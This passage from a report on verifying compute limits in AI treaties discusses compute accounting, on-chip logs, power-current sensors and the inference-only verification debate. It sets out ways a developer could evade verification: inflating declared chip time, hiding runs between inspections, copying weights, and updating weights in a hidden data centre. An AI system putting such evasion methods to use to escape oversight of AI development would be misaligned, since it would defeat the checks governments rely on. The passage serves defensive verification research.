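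Fine-tuning raises a similar problem. It starts from weights that already contain most of the capability, so it can add very little compute. A rule that counts the compute used to train every model in the chain would classify the fine-tuned model by that total, but would reveal little about what the last step changed. The Verifier has to test the finished model to learn that.

Heavy inference can add capability without changing any weights. A developer can let a model reason for longer, try many answers and keep the best, or connect it to tools and other copies of itself. The snapshots match a permitted model throughout, so the log contains no sign of a violation. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argues that the consequences depend on whether developers use the extra inference to give customers better answers or feed its results into further training. The log can expose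 further training, because the weights change.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor or control AI during inference. Fifteen use technology that companies already sell or run, but Ansari rates none as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can remove controls built into a model, though controls in the surrounding platform may survive.

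An agreement could limit how much computing power a developer uses for inference in its own research. Verifying that limit requires a different kind of record, because the Verifier has to know what each job was for as well as which weights the chip held.

### Found too late

A cheater with enough chips can finish a training run before the next inspection. With 100,000 H100s at a third of full speed, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes three and a half days. It would leave a snapshot on nearly 30 percent of the chips, so the next 64 chip inspections would almost certainly catch it. But if inspectors draw their sample once a month, the Prover could have had the model for nearly four weeks before the run is caught. More frequent inspections shorten this delay. Sending hashes to the Verifier immediately also shortens it, but only if the Prover must explain them promptly.

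By the time inspectors find the violation, the Prover may have copied the weights. A trillion 16-bit weights take up two terabytes, which fit on one ordinary disk. The Prover can delete the copy that inspectors know about, but inspectors can't use the logs to rule out others. The parties to an agreement can punish the violation and perhaps restrict the chips needed to run the model, but they can't reliably take the model away.

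Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep weights from leaving a data centre, and monitoring that data centre closely. This protects best against thieves and disloyal employees. If the owner is the cheater, the Verifier would need its own controls on everything that leaves the building, including disks. Ord expects growing use of inference could make models with freely available weights somewhat less important. The same reasoning applies to stolen or hidden copies, because a model that needs thousands of chips to perform at its best is less useful to someone who has only a few.

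### Accounting for all the computing power

Compute accounting is the general answer to undeclared work on known chips. Instead of looking for each possible trick, the Verifier adds up everything the chips could have done, subtracts the uses it has verified, and asks whether enough remains for a violation:

unexplained remainder = total capacity − verified use

Baker and colleagues treat this accounting as a separate task from checking declared runs and from searching for hidden data centres. An agreement needs all three, because accounting covers only the chips the Verifier knows about.

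Suppose an owner of 100,000 H100s has to account for 90 days:

| Use | Chip-days | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | 9,000,000 | 100% |
| Verified training | 5,400,000 | 60% |
| Verified inference | 2,700,000 | 30% |
| Confirmed idle or under repair | 450,000 | 5% |
| Unexplained remainder | 450,000 | 5% |

At a third of full speed, the remainder could supply 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so this account can't rule out a run above 10²⁵ FLOP. A careful Verifier would also allow for the cheater's chips running faster. If they ran at full speed, the remainder would have to be below 1.3 percent to rule out such a run.

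The longer a secret run may last, the harder it is to rule out, because even a small share of unexplained chip use adds up over time. The next table shows the largest unexplained share at which a year-long run on this owner's chips could still be ruled out.

| Limit | If hidden work runs at full speed | If it runs at a third of full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.3% | 1% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 3% | 10% |
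| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 16% | 48% |

Accounting is therefore much better at ruling out the largest runs than at enforcing a low threshold, and it can't detect the eight-chip job.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a ledger of this kind for AI companies. Each entry would record a job's chip-hours and details such as its purpose, user, model and data. An independent auditor would check the ledger, and companies would publish the share of their compute that goes to each purpose. Dean and Larsen don't consider the basic audit robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they estimate that further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried hard to cheat.

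An error of 6 percent would be acceptable for the main purpose, limiting the share of compute spent on making AI more capable. In the example given, that share falls from 66 to 20 percent. But the error is too large for a strict limit on single runs. For an owner of 100,000 H100s running at a third of full speed, 6 percent of a year's compute is 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

#### How honest-looking work creates slack

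A Prover could overstate how long a declared job took and use the extra chip time for something else. A replay shows only that the job leads to the declared result, not that it needed all the time claimed. The calculation doesn't account for this because it treats verified chip-days as fully used.

Redundant recomputation is one source of slack. To save memory, trainers often discard the activations from the first part of a step and recalculate them when the gradient requires them. Recalculating all of them takes up a quarter of the step's computation. The final weights are the same either way, apart from rounding, so the Prover could declare the recomputation without doing it.

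The Prover can achieve the same effect by overstating how inefficient a run was, because the Verifier may not know how close to full speed the chips could have run. If the Prover declares that its chips ran at 30 percent of full speed when they ran at 40 percent, the job took only three-quarters of the declared time.

Applied to the 5.4 million chip-days of training in the example, these two overstatements have the following effect:

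| What the Prover overstates | Chip-days really used | Chip-days freed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.4 million | 0 |
| Recomputation | 4.05 million | 1.35 million |
| Inefficiency | 4.05 million | 1.35 million |
| Both | 3.04 million | 2.36 million |

With both, the true remainder is 2.8 million chip-days, or 31 percent of capacity, although the account shows 5 percent. At a third of full speed, the chips could perform 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time.

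The Verifier could time a sample of each job on the trusted cluster and credit the Prover only with the time an efficient version needs. Developers would then have to explain or reduce their inefficiency, but this would also penalise honest ones. If an honest Prover ran at 30 percent when 40 was possible, 15 percent of its total capacity would become unexplained. Setting a fair figure requires a good model of how fast a given job can run on a given cluster, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. They also suggest predicting the job's power use, so that the Verifier could compare it with a measurement.

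Idle time needs its own check. Dean and Larsen give an example disclosure in which a company reports 7 percent of its compute as idle. If the Verifier had to take the company's word for that figure, the idle compute alone could hide more than the 6 percent error that Dean and Larsen hope to achieve.

### Measuring the current from outside

A sensor on the power supply can help with this because it doesn't depend on the Prover's records. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, from November 2026, tested the idea with a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that measures the current in a cable it surrounds. The experiment recorded 23.4 hours of a GPU's current while the chip was idle, training or running finished models.

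The detector, trained only on declared idle time and inference, flagged at least 99.9 percent of the short windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. It raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of honest work. That rate is good for one chip, but 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A Verifier would have to combine readings over longer periods or from many chips before investigating.

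The detector's accuracy depends on its reference recording. An incomplete recording causes obvious false alarms. When idle time was missing from the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle. A recording corrupted by secret training is more dangerous, because the detector can miss later training without warning. The Verifier should therefore make the reference recording itself, on a chip it controls and with code it has checked.

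For compute accounting, such a sensor could confirm that chips declared idle are idle and that chips declared for inference are not training. It can't distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one, so it is most useful under an agreement that bans all training on the monitored chips.

### Whether to verify inference only

In 2026, verification researchers began to dispute whether an agreement should allow any training at all. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes the two options. Under inference-only verification, the Verifier checks that the monitored chips run only permitted models and do nothing else. This check would support a worldwide pause on training. Under training verification, some training continues, and the Verifier checks that it follows agreed restrictions, such as a limit on FLOP. Plan A would start with inference only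 and add verified training later.

The main argument for starting with inference is that it is easier to check. The Verifier can compare the fixed weights with an approved list and recompute a single answer without repeating a long training run. Cryptographic proofs are also more practical for inference, and Anthropic suggests they could help verify compliance with rules that slow AI development.

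Inference also needs much less communication between chips than training does. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (2026) reports experiments in which bandwidth limits distinguished training from inference. The Verifier only has to measure how much data moves, not what it contains, so these limits expose fewer secrets than network taps do.

Supporters also expect the tools to make a pause less costly. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville) points out that a treaty to pause training today would probably require governments to shut down data centres, because the technical checks aren't ready. Verified inference would let the data centres reopen and serve customers. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the technology for Plan A would take one or two years to prepare.

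Lui warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into inference-only verification, but doesn't reject it. Training verification is harder, but it leaves governments more choices. Dean and Larsen, for example, propose a cap on research instead of a halt. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. If governments preferred a cap like this but researchers had developed only tools for verifying a full pause, no one could check whether developers were complying.

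There is also a technical objection, because much of the work in reinforcement learning is inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that a developer could generate the answers on monitored chips and update the weights in a small hidden data centre, so that training might continue almost as efficiently as before. It judges the current prototypes probably ineffective for this reason, and says that at least one of these measures would be needed to slow training substantially:

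- accounting for more than 95 percent of the monitored chips' computation or memory;
- erasing the chips' memory every few minutes, so that updated weights can't accumulate;
- repeating answers so accurately that less than 0.01 percent of the output could carry hidden data, compared with about 1 percent in current prototypes.

The assessment estimates that any of these measures would probably delay training by at least a year with today's algorithms. The estimate is much less certain for a period when AI itself is inventing new algorithms. A later note added that developing the measures at short notice looks feasible, and that some prototypes could appear within months.

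The case for verifying inference first is convincing if governments have already agreed to pause training and need something that works on existing chips. The case is weaker over the long term, because if the pause ends before training can be verified, the Verifier will have no way to check the training that follows.

On-chip logging could serve both kinds of agreement. Under an inference-only rule, the Prover would only have to show that the weights captured in a snapshot belonged to an approved model, and wouldn't need a training transcript. This would also address the objection about reinforcement learning, because chips secretly generating training answers would have to hold updated weights that are not on the approved list. If most of a Prover's chips were doing this, the first few inspections would probably expose it. But this requires logging firmware that the Prover can't defeat,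 and inference-only methods appeal to many researchers because they could work before such firmware exists.
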